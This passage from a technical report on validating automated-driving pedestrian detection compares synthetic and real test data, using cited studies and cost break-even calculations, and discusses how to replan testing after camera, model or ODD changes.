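Moustafa and colleagues present this as a concept and report no experiment, so they have not shown that the synthetic tests find weaknesses that also exist on the road, or that retraining removes them. The method also uses the same pipeline to generate test images and training images. A detector could learn how wheelchairs look in that pipeline's images and do better on the test without getting better at detecting real wheelchair users. To find out whether retraining has worked, the team needs real test cases kept out of training.

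Even if synthetic images work well for training, they may not be good test data. A detector may still improve when some training images are unrealistic, and a later test on real images will show whether it has, but unrealistic test images make the result itself wrong. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset of German traffic signs, reports a reality gap small enough for training but calls the requirements for test data "considerably higher". In their review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) find that researchers have explored synthetic data much less for validation than for training.

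Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, tested whether synthetic drone images lead to the same choice of model as real ones. In the first case, they compared four models for detecting road debris on 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, with the best model's F1 score falling from 0.742 to 0.667, but their ranking stayed the same. A team could have used the synthetic images to choose the best model, but not to measure how well it performed on real images.

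In the second case, four detectors of people and vehicles all scored higher on the synthetic images than on the real ones. The best detector on real images ranked last on synthetic ones. This reversal is weaker evidence against synthetic data than it seems, because the real images came from a general traffic dataset, while the synthetic ones showed scenes such as water rescues and illegal fishing. The top two detectors were also only 1.3 points apart on the real images, and the researchers did not calculate the uncertainty.

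The debris images also show that a generated test case can cost far more than the computing used to make it. A model screened each image, a person reviewed it, an annotator drew the boxes and a second annotator checked them. If the simulated wheelchair cases also needed €50 of labelling each, the simulator would become cheaper than staging at 1,369 cases instead of 897.

### Replanning after a change

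A new camera affects the archive most, because the 50 old clips may no longer represent what the detector will receive. The team has to show that they still do or discard them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce real-world test driving, including reusing data. It reports no published, validated method for judging whether existing data transfer to new sensor hardware, and no alternative that can fully replace test driving.

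The change also makes simulation more competitive. Staging the 300 cases again costs €45,000 if the team can reuse its preparations. The team can also reuse the simulator's streets and 3D models, so it pays €50,000 to validate the simulator again and €1,500 for rendering. Simulation now becomes cheaper than staging at 345 cases instead of 897, not counting the work of adjusting the simulated camera. A team that expects to change its sensors several times therefore has more reason to build a simulator than the cost of the first test suggests.

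When only the model changes, the team can replay all its real recordings at little cost. Most new money should go to replacing cases that developers have seen and to checking the simulator with the new model, because the reality gap can differ greatly between models. In the debris test by Zhi and colleagues, one model's false alarms rose from 1.9 per real image to 10.2 per synthetic image, while another's rose from 0.3 to 1.2.

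If the makers extend the ODD, they need new cases mainly for the added part. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) proposes dividing an ODD into small sections, called micro-ODDs, and deriving separate test cases for each. An extension then adds sections and leaves the existing ones in place. In the paper's simulated tests, cubes of various sizes represent obstacles. This is a cheap way to test whether a car detects something in its path, but it can't show whether a detector recognises a wheelchair user.

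The old sections still need some of the budget. A detector retrained for night driving may perform worse in daylight, so the team has to rerun the daytime tests. It also has to recalculate the overall miss rate, because daytime encounters now make up a smaller share of the total.
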